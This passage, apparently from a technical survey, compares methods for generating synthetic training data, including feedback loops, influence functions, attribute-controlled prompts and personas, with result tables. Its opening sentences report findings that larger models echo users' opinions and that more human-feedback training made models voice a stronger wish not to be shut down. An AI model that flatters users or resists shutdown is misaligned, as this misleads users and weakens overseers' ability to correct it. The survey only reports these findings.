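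People who checked samples agreed with 90% to 100% of the labels. The tests also led to the new findings that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's opinions back to them, and that more training on human feedback made models express a stronger desire not to be shut down.

Later research doesn't overturn these findings, but it gives reasons to be more careful with filtering. The judge in *DKL* was also filtering test questions, and it missed about 29% of the bad ones. Kohli's results show that adding more judges would help less than one might expect. *Preference Leakage* (2025) finds that when a model marks a test, it gives inflated scores to students whose training data came from a related model.

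Keeping only the most confident matches also favours statements that express a trait plainly. This probably contributes to the high agreement among human checkers, and it leaves few borderline cases in the tests. Such gaps are harder to notice in a test than in training data. A student model trained on data with gaps will do worse on gold data, but a model that behaves badly only in borderline cases will pass a test that has none.

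## Feedback from the student that steers generation

Filtering and weighting can only choose among existing texts. Steering methods use the student's results to change what the generator writes next. In the earlier example, a subtopic makes up 10% of real data but only 1% of 10,000 generated examples. If the generator writes 1,000 more texts on that subtopic, its share rises to 10% (1,100 of 11,000) without discarding any existing texts.

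But someone first has to find out that the subtopic is missing. A student's results can show this only if its validation examples include the subtopic, so it matters a great deal whether those examples are generated or real.

### ProGen's loop

In *PROGEN*, Ye, Gao and colleagues (2022) added a feedback loop to ZeroGen, with GPT2-XL as the generator again. It uses no real data:

1. Generate a validation set with the plain ZeroGen prompt.
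2. Generate 1,000 training examples.
3. Train a student on all the training examples so far.
4. Draw up to 10,000 of these examples at random and estimate how much each one helps the student on the validation set.
5. Keep the 50 most helpful.
6. Generate another 1,000 examples, with a few of the 50 in the prompt for the generator to imitate.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 until there are 100 batches, or 100,000 examples.

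Using the helpful examples in every prompt made the new texts too similar, so ProGen uses them only half the time. Including up to about eight examples in a prompt improved the student, but including more did not always help. Showing only reviews with the wanted label also helped, as did introducing them without naming that label ("The movie review is:").

### How an influence function scores an example

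Step 4 requires an estimate of how the student's validation loss would change if one training example counted slightly more. Retraining the student to find out would take 10,000 training runs per round. An *influence function*, a tool from statistics that Koh and Liang applied to neural networks in 2017, estimates the change from a single trained student:

influence(z) = −∇L_val · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

The formula is easiest to read from right to left.

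- ∇ℓ(z) is the direction in parameter space that raises the loss on example z fastest. Giving z more weight pushes the parameters the opposite way, hence the minus sign.
- H, the Hessian, records how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. Where it curves sharply, the other examples hold the parameters in place, and one example can hardly move them. Multiplying by H⁻¹ turns the push from z into the movement that would result.
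- ∇L_val records how fast the validation loss rises in each direction, so the whole product is the predicted change in that loss.

A negative influence means that the validation loss would fall, and ProGen keeps the 50 examples with the most negative values.

To see the effect of H, suppose a student has two parameters, H is diagonal with entries 10 and 1, and ∇L_val is (1, 1). One training example has the gradient (2, 1) and another has (1, 2). Without H, both would score −3. With H, the first scores −(2/10 + 1) = −1.2 and the second −(1/10 + 2) = −2.1. The second is more helpful because it mostly moves the parameter that the other data constrain less. SunGen's rule for updating weights is the same product without H and with the opposite sign.

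ProGen, like SunGen, computes the validation loss with reverse cross-entropy because some of the generated validation labels are wrong. Suppose the student is 99% sure of the true label of two validation reviews, one stored with the right label and one with the wrong label. With cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the student's output is 99 times as large for the wrongly labelled review, so the loop would favour training examples that repeat its error. Reverse cross-entropy makes the two gradients equal in size.

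Ye and colleagues tested this by flipping 40% of the labels in a human-labelled dataset. They removed the examples that each version of the formula rated most helpful and retrained the student. With clean validation labels, removing either version's choices lowered accuracy. When the labels were flipped, removing the robust version's choices still lowered accuracy, but removing the cross-entropy version's choices barely did, so those examples had not been especially useful.

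### What the loop adds

Ye and colleagues compared ProGen with ZeroGen on five datasets of film, product and restaurant reviews, using three prompts for each. With 100,000 examples, switching from ZeroGen to ProGen raised DistilBERT's average accuracy from 82.94% to 86.51% and the LSTM's from 75.56% to 80.99%. With gold data, DistilBERT reached 89.73% and the LSTM 83.21%.

Most of DistilBERT's gain came from one weak prompt. The table shows the film version of each prompt, with averages over all five datasets.

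| Prompt | ZeroGen | ProGen |
|---|---|---|
| "Positive Movie Review:" | 77.24 | 86.29 |
| "The movie review in positive sentiment is:" | 85.43 | 86.32 |
| The same, with an invented film title | 86.16 | 86.93 |

The two better prompts gained less than a point each. The loop therefore mainly protects against a bad prompt, which a user without gold data can't recognise. On Elec, the Amazon reviews of electronics, the loop raised the correctness of the weak prompt's labels from 62% to 74%, and that of the other two prompts' labels by only about one point each. The texts also became closer to real reviews, as measured by MAUVE, and slightly more repetitive.

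Some of the gain does not depend on choosing helpful examples. Ye and colleagues also ran the loop with randomly chosen generated examples in the prompt, and with real examples.

| Examples in the prompt | SST-2 | Elec | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ZeroGen) | 82.77 | 85.35 | 87.84 |
| Generated, chosen at random | 86.81 | 87.94 | 87.96 |
| Generated, chosen by influence with cross-entropy | 86.77 | 87.74 | 89.12 |
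| Generated, chosen by influence with the robust loss (ProGen) | 87.20 | 89.00 | 89.39 |
| Real | 90.20 | 91.02 | 91.43 |

On SST-2, adding random examples to the prompt accounts for 4.04 of the 4.43 points that ProGen gained, and the remaining 0.39 is smaller than the spread between prompts. Selecting the examples mattered more on Elec, where it added 1.06 of 3.65 points, and on Yelp, where it produced almost the whole gain. Across the three datasets, about 70% of the improvement came from having any examples in the prompt, which requires no student, validation set or influence function. Random examples probably help because even a mediocre generated review gives GPT2-XL more information about the task than a one-line prompt does.

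Real examples did better still, by two to three points. The comparison favors them because they came from the test set, though Ye and colleagues removed generated texts that closely copied them. Even so, anyone who can collect some real reviews should probably try putting them in the prompt before building a feedback loop.

ProGen also matched or beat ZeroGen with 1% of the data (1,000 examples against 100,000). Most of a large zero-shot dataset is redundant, which makes this result less dramatic. In another of the paper's experiments, a student trained on a random tenth of a generated SST-2 dataset did about as well as one trained on the whole dataset. Using fewer examples matters most when each one comes from an expensive commercial model.

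ProGen, like SunGen, takes its validation set from the generator, so the set can't reveal kinds of text that the generator never writes. A poor first batch can also steer later generation in the wrong direction, because a mislabelled validation example makes similar mislabelled training examples look useful.

### Errors on real examples

A real validation set can reveal what the generated data lack. Wang, Zhou and Sachan (2023), in *Let’s Synthesize Step by Step*, use one in a method called S3:

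1. Ask the generator, GPT-3.5, for reasons behind each label, such as great acting or an intriguing plot for a positive review. Then have it write examples based on a few of these reasons at a time. Tasks with two texts skip the reasons.
2. Train a student on the generated data and test it on real validation examples.
3. For every example that the student gets wrong, ask the generator for a similar one with the same correct label.
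4. Add the new examples, retrain the student from scratch and repeat, usually for two rounds.

The idea resembles boosting, in which each new model concentrates on the errors of the earlier ones. Wang and colleagues argue that the student's errors mark the difference between the real and generated distributions, so examples modelled on them fill the gap. Their argument depends on the student having learned the generated data perfectly. In practice, a student also makes mistakes because it is small or a review is ambiguous, and more examples may not help with either.

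Correcting a surplus by adding examples also takes much more new data than correcting a shortage. If half of 10,000 generated reviews are about superhero films, compared with 5% of real ones, restoring the balance would take another 90,000 reviews, all of other films.

The table compares S3 with GoldGen, a version that generates a similar example for every validation example, not only the ones the student got wrong. The student is DistilBERT, and the AdversarialQA figures are exact-match scores.

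| Training data | IMDb | QNLI | RTE | AdversarialQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroGen | 84.28 | 71.19 | 59.93 | 6.33 |
| GoldGen | 87.93 | 78.31 | 64.25 | 11.63 |
| S3 | 89.00 | 79.92 | 73.29 | 12.50 |
| Gold data | 87.93 | 88.05 | 58.12 | 18.60 |

Wang and colleagues report that S3 improves on ZeroGen by an average of 9.48 points, but the ZeroGen figures are the original ones from GPT2-XL, a far weaker generator. GoldGen is a fairer comparison, and concentrating on errors gives S3 a gain of 2.73 points over it. Two thirds of this gain comes from RTE, the smallest dataset, where scores are least reliable. On the other three tasks, S3 beats GoldGen by about one or two points.

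S3 also used a lot of real data. The validation set it describes as small was the whole original training set, with 25,000 labelled reviews for IMDb and 105,000 pairs for QNLI. A student trained directly on this data would score eight points higher on QNLI. The experiment therefore shows that using the student's errors on real data can improve generated data, but not that the method helps people who have few real examples.

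*LLM2LLM* (Lee, Wattanawong and colleagues, 2024) starts with between 20 and a few thousand real examples and uses them for both training and feedback. The student, Llama-2-7B, trains on the real examples and is then tested on them. For each one it still gets wrong, GPT-3.5 writes one new example that tests the same idea. The student then retrains from its original parameters on the enlarged dataset, and the loop runs ten times.

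New examples are modelled only on real ones, which limits both errors and the growth of the dataset. If the student got half of 100 real examples wrong in every round, ten rounds would bring the total to 600. If generated examples could also serve as models, the total would be 100 × 1.5¹⁰, or about 5,800. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, allowing this produced 4,302 new examples and an accuracy of 18.32%, while the stricter rule produced 471 new examples and an accuracy of 23.75%.

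Gains were largest when real data was scarcest. With 74 GSM8K problems, accuracy rose from 0.99% to 19.56%, while with all 7,473 it rose from 36.01% to 41.24%. The next table separates the effect of targeting errors from that of having more data. Besides GSM8K and SST-2, the tasks are CaseHOLD (legal rulings), SNIPS (requests to a voice assistant) and TREC (types of question). The rewriting method, AugGPT, produces variants of every example, whether or not the student got it right.

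| Additions to the real examples | GSM8K | CaseHOLD | SNIPS | TREC | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.59 | 28.78 | 60.14 | 26.20 | 52.87 |
| Copies with words swapped, inserted or deleted | 15.16 | 62.19 | 91.43 | 72.40 | 63.19 |
| Rewritten versions of every example | 18.12 | 63.42 | 89.86 | 32.80 | 88.07 |
| New examples for errors (LLM2LLM) | 23.73 | 64.50 | 92.14 | 78.80 | 92.66 |
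| More real examples | 19.86 | 37.11 | 89.00 | 89.20 | 72.94 |

Even copies with shuffled words, which need no language model, produced most of the improvement on four of the five tasks. Targeting errors beat indiscriminate rewriting by one to six points on every task except TREC, where the rewriting method did strangely badly. Results with so little data seem erratic. On CaseHOLD, altered copies helped far more than a similar number of new real examples, but this may be due more to how long the students trained than to what they trained on.

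When Lee and colleagues generated all the GSM8K examples in one round instead of ten, accuracy fell from 23.73% to 16.30%. A student makes different mistakes after learning from the first additions, and later rounds can target those mistakes.

The errors come from the student's own training examples, so they run out as the student memorises those examples. With 40 SST-2 sentences, ten rounds produced only 14 new examples. A student can also get all its training examples right and still fail on kinds of text that those examples don't include.

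A profile of the student's weaknesses may be more informative than a list of individual errors. Cognitive Diagnosis-based Synthesis, a 2025 method, generates data from such a profile. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) uses this method as a baseline.

### Training the generator on influence

ProGen, S3 and LLM2LLM change only the prompt. *Montessori-Instruct* (Li, Yu and Xiong, 2024) instead changes the generator's parameters to make it more likely to write useful examples. The generator is Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the student, which learns to follow instructions, is the base version of the same model.

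They measure influence more directly than ProGen does:

influence(x, y) = L_ref(student) − L_ref(student after one training step on x, y)

Here x is an instruction, y is its answer, and L_ref is the student's loss on a set of reference examples. A helpful pair lowers the loss, so in this version positive values are good. The procedure is:

1. Train the student briefly on 1,000 generated examples.
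2. Generate 10,000 more, with several instructions from each prompt, and measure the influence of each one separately, returning the student to the same state every time.
3. From instructions written for the same prompt, form pairs of a helpful one (x⁺) and a harmful one (x⁻). This gave 6,792 pairs.
4. Train the generator on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO).
5. Generate 10,000 new examples with the updated generator and train a fresh student on them.

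DPO minimises

−log σ(β log[M\*(x⁺)/M(x⁺)] − β log[M\*(x⁻)/M(x⁻)])

where M is the original generator, M\* is the one in training, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how far M\* may drift from M. The loss falls when M\* raises the probability of the helpful instruction, relative to the original generator, by more than that of the harmful one.

The method needs a reference set but no human labels. The reference set here was Alpaca GPT-4, which contains 52,000 instructions with answers from GPT-4, so a pair counts as helpful if it makes the student's answers more like GPT-4's.

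The table shows results for students trained on 10,000 examples from each source. The length-adjusted win rate compares each student with the one trained on the original generator's data, so that student scores 50 by definition. MT-Bench tests conversation and is scored out of 10.

| Source of the examples | Win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 50.00 | 6.49 |
| GPT-4o | 54.95 | 5.92 |
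| Original generator, adapted LLM2LLM | 52.63 | 6.52 |
| Original generator, influential examples in the prompt | 50.59 | 6.62 |
| Generator trained on GPT-4o's quality scores | 53.42 | 6.73 |
| Generator trained on influence, one round | 54.92 | 6.90 |
| Generator trained on influence, two rounds | 56.82 | 7.09 |

After two rounds, an 8-billion-parameter generator produced better training data than GPT-4o. The gains were small or absent on tests further from the reference data. For example, accuracy rose from 58.76% to 60.05% on GSM8K and fell slightly on GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

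Putting influential examples in the prompt, much as ProGen does, added almost nothing here. The original generator's prompts already contained eight example instructions, so it had the benefit that random examples gave ProGen. Li and colleagues also selected much less strictly, keeping the top half of the examples instead of the best 50. Still, the result makes it doubtful that ProGen's selection step would help much with a modern generator and a good few-shot prompt.

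Training the generator on a judge's quality scores, without measuring the student at all, achieved about 70% of the first round's gain in win rate.

### Training a writer of instructions for the generator

DPO trains the generator, which requires access to its parameters. This rules out commercial models and takes a lot of compute for very large ones. In *OPTIMSYN*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) leave the generator unchanged and train a smaller model, the *prompter*, to instruct it. The prompter reads a source document and writes a rubric, a list of qualities that the question and answer should have. The generator, Qwen3-235B, then writes one question and answer from the document and the rubric. Because it uses source documents, OptimSyn combines feedback with reference data.

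The prompter learns by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several outputs and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high reward. It writes five rubrics for each document, and each resulting question-and-answer pair earns

R = V · I − 0.1 · (1 − V)

V is 1 if the pair passes simple format and safety checks, and 0 otherwise. I is the pair's influence on the student, scaled between 0 and 1. Fan and colleagues estimate it by comparing the direction in which training on the pair would move the student's parameters with the direction that would lower the student's loss on real validation questions.

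A rubric's score depends on how its reward compares with those of the other four rubrics for the same document. If the rewards are 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so the rubrics score −1.5, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.5. Training makes rubrics with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. After training, the rubrics relied less on general words such as "focus" and "short" and more on specific qualities such as logical soundness.

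In the medical experiment, a Qwen3-8B student averaged 45.3 on six tests before training and 53.4 after training on the resulting data. Much of that gain could come from the documents and the large generator, so Fan and colleagues also trained prompters with three kinds of text-quality score as the reward. Students trained on data from those prompters averaged 47.8 to 50.1, at least three points lower than with influence as the reward.

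One of the six tests, MedQA, is compromised because its test questions also served as the validation set. Without it, the influence reward still beats the best quality score, 52.3 to 49.7.

### How much real data and computing the signal needs

Fan and colleagues also varied the number of real validation questions used to compute the reward. This experiment gives the clearest evidence of how much real data an influence signal needs.

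| Validation questions | Average on six medical tests |
|---|---|
| 100, at random | 46.7 |
| 300, at random | 46.3 |
| 500, at random | 50.1 |
| 800, at random | 53.3 |
| All 1,273 | 53.4 |

With 100 or 300 random questions, the influence reward did worse than all three quality scores. Choosing the 100 questions to cover a wide range of content or skills raised the average to between 49.0 and 50.5. A user with fewer than about 500 real examples may therefore do as well with a quality judge, at least on tasks like these.

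With enough validation data, influence seems to predict utility well. In random subsets of 2,000 generated examples, total influence explained 57% of the variation in the student's accuracy. Kim and colleagues' five factors explained 32.5% of the variation in a student's improvement, but the datasets they compared differed far more from one another.

But computing influence is slow. ProGen spends about seven minutes per round on scoring, or nearly 12 hours over 100 rounds. It takes 28 hours in all to produce 100,000 examples, while ZeroGen produced 200,000 in 12 hours. Montessori-Instruct takes 5.8 seconds in total per training example with an 8-billion-parameter student, compared with 0.5 seconds for plain generation. OptimSyn's reinforcement learning took about ten hours on eight high-end graphics processors.

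None of these comparisons gives the simpler method the same amount of compute. The compute needed for 10,000 Montessori-Instruct examples would be enough to generate and train on about 120,000 plain ones. The larger dataset might produce a better student, as it sometimes did in AgoraBench. Steering may still be better, because extra examples from a fixed prompt bring diminishing returns, but this would be easy to test.

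### Whether data for one student suit another

A dataset shaped by one student model's errors could be a poor fit for another. If so, users would have to repeat the whole process whenever they changed student models.

In experiments so far, a single trained generator or prompter has helped several different students. Li and colleagues trained a generator on the preferences of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, then used its data to train Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen1.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. All four did better than with data from the original generator. Measuring influence on the small student also cuts the time per example from 5.8 to 1.8 seconds. Fan and colleagues used one trained prompter for Qwen3 students with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and all three improved on most tests.

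These results suggest that much of what makes training data influential for one student makes it useful to any student. TinyLlama and Gemma both learn more from a clear, detailed task than from a trivial one. In Montessori-Instruct, the trained generator wrote longer instructions and fewer simple requests for translation or calculation, and neither change is specific to one student model.

However, both experiments compared borrowed data with a weak alternative, either unsteered data or no extra training, rather than with data steered by the second student itself, so the loss from borrowing is unknown. It is probably larger for methods based on errors, since a stronger student can already answer many of the questions that a weaker one got wrong. Lago and colleagues' finding that generated examples are often easy for one student and hard for another supports this.

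The best amount of data can also differ between students, even with the same prompter. In OptimSyn's medical experiment, the 8-billion-parameter student stopped improving at 25,000 to 30,000 examples on most tests, while the 14-billion-parameter student did best overall with 40,000, the largest number tried.

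## Controlling attributes in the prompt

In attribute control, someone decides in advance which properties of the texts should vary, and each prompt asks for one combination of them, such as a short opinion piece about the economy, set in Africa. ZeroGen's invented film titles are a simple case with a single attribute. Unlike the steering methods, attribute control doesn't require training a student to find out what a dataset lacks.

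Plain zero-shot generation samples x from P(x | T(y)), where T(y) is the prompt for label y. Attribute control first draws a combination of attribute values, a, and puts it in the prompt along with the label. The texts for one label then follow

P(x | y) = Σₐ P(a | y) · P(x | T(y, a))

The user chooses P(a | y), the share of texts with label y that get each combination of attributes a. With a plain prompt, these shares depend on which attributes the generator tends to produce.

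Raising the sampling temperature also increases variety, but it makes unlikely words more likely everywhere, so the user can't target the missing subjects. *SimpleStrat* divides the possible answers into groups and samples from each. In its extreme example, a language model asked to play rock, paper, scissors chose rock 99 times out of 100. Drawing one of the three options at random and putting it in the prompt removes this bias at any temperature. In creative writing, SimpleStrat's output was about as varied at temperature 0 as at temperature 1. *Intent Factored Generation* combines the two approaches by sampling a few keywords at a high temperature, then writing the text from them.

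Attribute control also differs from using reference data because the prompt contains no real documents. A person or a model supplies the attribute values, so the texts can vary only in ways that the person or model proposed.

### AttrPrompt step by step

The best-known version is AttrPrompt, from Yu, Zhuang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator*. The generator is GPT-3.5, which also helps to choose the attributes:

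1. Ask the model which attributes matter for the task. For New York Times articles, its suggestions included subtopic, style, sources, location and length.
2. Have a person pick the useful ones, in this case subtopic, location, style and length.
3. Ask the model for values of each attribute, and again have a person choose. Lengths and styles are the same for every class, but each class has its own subtopics.
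4. Ask the model for the five classes most similar to each class, and remove any subtopic that also fits one of them. For "economy", the model suggested the effect of trade tariffs on manufacturers, which could equally belong to "international business".
5. For every new text, draw one value of each attribute at random, fill in the prompt, and store the result with its class label.

Ten subtopics, 6 locations, 5 styles and 2 lengths give 10 × 6 × 5 × 2 = 600 combinations per class, or fewer if step 4 removes any subtopics. The New York Times task has 26 classes, so 26 plain prompts become up to 15,600 different ones. Yu and colleagues generated about 9,000 articles, or 346 per class. Drawing 346 times at random from 600 combinations gives about 263 distinct combinations, so most occur once or not at all.

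However, the number of combinations is a poor measure of variety. A third length option would raise it from 600 to 900 without adding any subjects.

### Results on tasks with many classes

Yu and colleagues tested AttrPrompt on four tasks with 23 to 50 classes each: predicting the topic of a news article, the product category of an Amazon review, the community of a Reddit post and the subject of a StackExchange question. They generated as many texts as the gold training set contained and used BERT-base as the student. The table gives accuracy in percent.

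| Method | New York Times | Amazon | Reddit | StackExchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 answers directly | 74.16 | 59.55 | 67.00 | 44.70 |
| Student, plain prompt | 75.47 | 57.34 | 53.48 | 42.88 |
| Student, AttrPrompt without step 4 | 80.40 | 61.67 | 61.22 | 45.90 |
| Student, AttrPrompt | 81.30 | 66.08 | 63.33 | 48.99 |
| Student, gold data | 83.80 | 82.23 | 84.22 | 67.56 |

AttrPrompt raised accuracy by 6 to 10 points over the plain prompt. It came within 3 points of gold data on the news articles but was 16 to 21 points behind on the other three tasks.

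The test sets slightly favour generated data. They contain 50 texts from every class, and the generated training sets are also balanced, whereas the largest class in the gold news data has 357 times as many articles as the smallest. This difference in balance may also explain why adding generated texts to the gold data helped so much on StackExchange, the least balanced task. Plain-prompt texts raised accuracy there by 7.0 points and AttrPrompt texts by 9.3, so most of the benefit did not depend on the attributes.

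AttrPrompt matched or beat the plain prompt's full dataset on all four tasks with 5% of the plain prompt's query budget. The full set of plain news articles cost about $6.80, and 5% of that is 34 cents. Each AttrPrompt article costs more because its prompt is longer, so 34 cents buys roughly 330 of them. The money saved is trivial, but about 13 varied articles per class trained the student model as well as 346 plain ones.

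AttrPrompt helped less when there were fewer classes. With 6,000 generated texts and DistilBERT as the student, it added 8.4 points on AGNews, which has four classes, but only 0.3 on IMDb, which has two. The gain also depends on the student's pretraining. When Yu and colleagues trained only a simple classifier on fixed embeddings from SentenceBERT, a model built to represent the meaning of sentences, Amazon accuracy was 67.55% with the plain prompt and 68.10% with AttrPrompt. Both scores are higher than BERT-base achieved with AttrPrompt, so on this task choosing a better student helped as much as adding attributes.

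### From varied prompts to better students

Yu and colleagues attribute these gains to diversity, arguing that varied prompts produce varied texts, which train better student models. AttrPrompt's texts were more varied within each class. On StackExchange, the average similarity of two texts from the same class fell from 0.80 to 0.38, compared with 0.20 for gold data. The vocabulary grew less, from 13,300 to 17,800 words, while the gold data contained 52,300.

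Across the whole news dataset, though, average similarity rose from 0.135 to 0.182. Articles from different classes became more alike, probably because they shared the same locations and styles. This may well help the student, because it can no longer use these incidental features to tell classes apart. Lower overall similarity therefore did not indicate the better dataset.

Yu and colleagues tested the effect of variety more directly by fixing one attribute at a single value, such as one location for all articles, and letting the others vary. Each dataset had 50 texts per class. Most of these restrictions lowered the student's accuracy. They then took the value of each attribute that had done best on its own and combined these values in every prompt. The student did much worse than with random combinations. The generator and the number of texts stayed the same, so variety seems to matter.

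Increasing the temperature could not replace controlling attributes in the prompt. Going from a temperature of 1 to 2 raised accuracy on news articles only from 76.00% to 76.55% with the plain prompt, and lowered it from 81.30% to 79.47% with AttrPrompt.

Variety explains only part of the gain. Step 4, which removes ambiguous subtopics, accounts for about half the total gain on Amazon and StackExchange. It narrows the range of texts and makes their labels clearer. A list of subtopics also specifies what a class should contain, which a bare label name may not.

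### Obedience, odd combinations and balance

Attributes help only if the generator follows them. Yu and colleagues checked 100 articles by hand, and 96 had the location given in the prompt. They did not report such a check for style or length, and language models often miss a requested word count.

Following the requested attributes matters most when those attributes are also the labels. *Generating Diverse and Verified Synthetic Clinical Notes with Labels by Construction* (2026) samples a patient's details before a model writes the hospital letter, so the details to label as private are known in advance. In *Attribute-Aware Controlled Product Generation with LLMs for E-commerce* (2026), a model that extracts product attributes reached 60.5% accuracy when trained on generated data, 60.8% when trained on real data, and 68.8% when trained on a mix of the two. The test covered only correct product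 descriptions, so it doesn't show how the model would handle wrong or missing attributes.

Drawing each attribute independently can produce combinations that make little sense. One of AttrPrompt's articles for the class "federal budget" describes cuts in Japan's federal budget, but Japan is not a federation. The Amazon attributes include five levels of user experience, from "worst" to "excellent", and four styles, one of which is a recommendation. One prompt in twenty therefore asks for a recommendation based on the worst experience, a combination that must be rare in real reviews.

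Independent draws also give every value the same share, while real data are rarely balanced. To measure where articles were set, Yu and colleagues trained a classifier on AttrPrompt's articles, using the locations in their prompts as labels. It placed 68.01% of the plain-prompt articles in North America and 0.69% in Africa. These figures are approximate, because the classifier agreed with human annotators on only 82 of 100 plain-prompt articles and had to assign a location even to the many that mention no clear one. The imbalance is still large, since equal shares would put about 17% of articles in each of the six continents.

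The gold articles also lean heavily towards North America, so in this respect the plain prompt resembles the real newspaper better than AttrPrompt does. Balance helps if the student should work equally well for every region, or if the location would otherwise be a misleading clue to the class. In the plain-prompt data, for example, tennis articles were set in Oceania more often than in North America, while the gold data showed the opposite. A student could learn a false connection between Australia and tennis. Balance is less useful if nearly all the articles the student will classify are about North America, because five sixths of the balanced training set is about other regions.

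Yu and colleagues did not compare balanced attributes with realistic proportions, so their results don't show which works better for their tasks. Later projects differ on whether to match real proportions. The clinical notes depart from real frequencies by design, because they were meant to be a demanding test. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas-USA*, a collection of 6 million invented Americans for use in prompts, follows census statistics on where people live and what they do for a living.

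### Style and topic

AttrPrompt varies style and subject together, so its results don't show which matters more. *The Significance of Style Diversity in Annotation-Free Synthetic Data Generation* (Abbasiantaeb, Belligoli and colleagues, 2026) varied them separately. The student has to identify what a user wants from a chatbot, such as to change a booking. Topic attributes included the destination and the number of travellers. Style attributes described how the user writes, for example in short keywords, slang with emojis or aggressive demands.

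GPT-4.1-mini generated 1,000 conversations for each condition. One test set came from a travel company's real chatbot and the other from a public dataset written largely by trained workers. The table gives accuracy in percent for two student models, Llama-3.2-1B and the much smaller DistilRoBERTa.

| Attributes in the prompt | Company, Llama | Company, DistilRoBERTa | Public, Llama | Public, DistilRoBERTa |
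|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0 | 63.4 | 74.8 | 79.5 |
| Topic | 71.5 | 59.5 | 76.6 | 76.4 |
| Style | 75.1 | 66.2 | 78.1 | 81.3 |
| Topic and style | 72.2 | 67.1 | 77.4 | 78.5 |

Style attributes helped in all four cases. Topic attributes on their own helped the larger student but lowered the smaller one's score by 3 to 4 points. The gain from style was larger on the company's data, where real customers write less uniformly than paid workers do.

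Another experiment suggests that a student can learn to recognise a class by its machine-written style, which real users' messages don't have. Abbasiantaeb and colleagues trained a student on generated data for two of the classes and human data for the rest. The average F1 for the two generated classes was 0.38, compared with 0.84 when the data for every class were generated.

These results don't show that topics are unimportant in general. Changing a destination from Rome to Oslo changes one word in a request but not the user's intent, whereas AttrPrompt's subtopics, such as defence spending within the federal budget, change most of the article. An attribute probably helps to the extent that it varies something the student model would otherwise get wrong.

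### Building the attributes automatically

AttrPrompt still needs a person to choose the attributes. TreeSynth, which Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced in *TREESYNTH*, leaves this to a language model. It starts from a description of the whole task, such as school mathematics problems, and divides it repeatedly:

1. Have the model write ten problems that fit the description and differ as much as possible.
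2. Ask which single property best separates them. It might be the type of number, with the values "integer" and "fraction".
3. Ask for the values that the ten problems missed, such as "decimal" and "percentage".
4. Make each value a branch with its own narrower description. If there are too many values to list, keep one branch and draw a value at random whenever it is needed.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 within every branch, up to four levels deep.
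6. Write ten problems for each final branch, using all the values on the path that leads to it.

TreeSynth chooses the next attribute separately for each branch, so it doesn't have to combine values that make no sense together. For example, a branch for Japan would not need to include federal budgets.

Wang and colleagues compared TreeSynth with repeatedly prompting GPT-4o for the same kind of data. GPT-4o also wrote the answers. Both methods produced 100,000 examples for mathematics and code, and 4,000 for SimpleToM, which tests reasoning about what other people know. The table gives the percentage of test questions each student answered correctly.

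| Test | Llama-3.1-8B, repeated prompt | Llama-3.1-8B, TreeSynth | Qwen2.5-7B, repeated prompt | Qwen2.5-7B, TreeSynth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 54.89 | 66.72 | 83.24 | 86.35 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 24.28 | 30.34 | 62.76 | 66.84 |
| HumanEval (code) | 45.73 | 50.00 | 80.49 | 80.49 |
| MBPP (code) | 44.8 | 50.8 | 59.6 | 62.8 |
| SimpleToM | 46 | 65 | 56 | 82 |

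TreeSynth did better in nine of the ten comparisons and tied in the other. Average similarity between texts fell too, for example from 0.45 to 0.35 on GSM8K-style problems. Wang and colleagues call the baseline "temperature sampling", but its temperature was 0.7, below the standard setting of 1, so the experiment doesn't show how TreeSynth compares with sampling at a high temperature. TreeSynth also beat the human-written training sets for mathematics, but those contained fewer than 8,000 problems each.

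The prompts instruct the model to produce branches that cover the whole task without overlapping, but nothing guarantees that it will. *CircuitSynth* (2026) argues that TreeSynth has trouble with things that belong in several categories at once. *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation* (2026), which builds similar trees, warns that every new level may miss a branch, as when a list of domestic cats omits shorthairs. These losses multiply, so if each level captured 90% of what exists, four levels would capture only about 66%.

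Generating the same number of problems for each final branch doesn't guarantee a balanced dataset. If the model divides geometry into two final branches and algebra into ten, algebra gets five times as many problems, only because the model divided it more finely.

The tree also can't cover material the model hasn't learned. *To See is Not to Master* (2026) used TreeSynth data to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to use an unfamiliar programming library. On one test, the share of problems solved at the first attempt rose from 15.86% to 19.29%. The same amount of data from a method designed for private libraries raised it to 32.31%.

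*Privasis* (2026) generates fictional private records. It first sets attributes such as the type of record, then has the model revise each draft. A revision scores higher if a language model prefers it and if it increases the diversity of the whole collection, measured by the Vendi score. This guards against varied prompts producing similar texts.

### Personas

A persona, a short description of an imagined person, can replace a list of attributes. The same prompt for a mathematics problem should produce different results with a removal driver as the persona than with a chemist. In *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas* (2024), Ge, Chan and colleagues built Persona Hub, a collection of about a billion personas. They gave a language model web pages and asked who would be likely to read, write or like each one. This can miss people who leave few traces online, so they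 also asked the model who was close to each persona. A children's nurse, for example, led to a child with a chronic illness. They repeated this second step six times and removed near-duplicates. The text of the web pages shaped the personas but does not appear in the final prompts.

Ge and colleagues had GPT-4 write a math problem for each of 1.09 million personas and had GPT-4o solve the problems. After training on 1.07 million of these problems and their solutions, Qwen2-7B answered 64.9% of MATH questions correctly, compared with 49.6% for the developer's instruction-tuned version. Two experts found 7 invalid problems in a sample of 200. However, the comparison doesn't include a model trained on a million problems written without personas, so it doesn't show how much the personas contributed.

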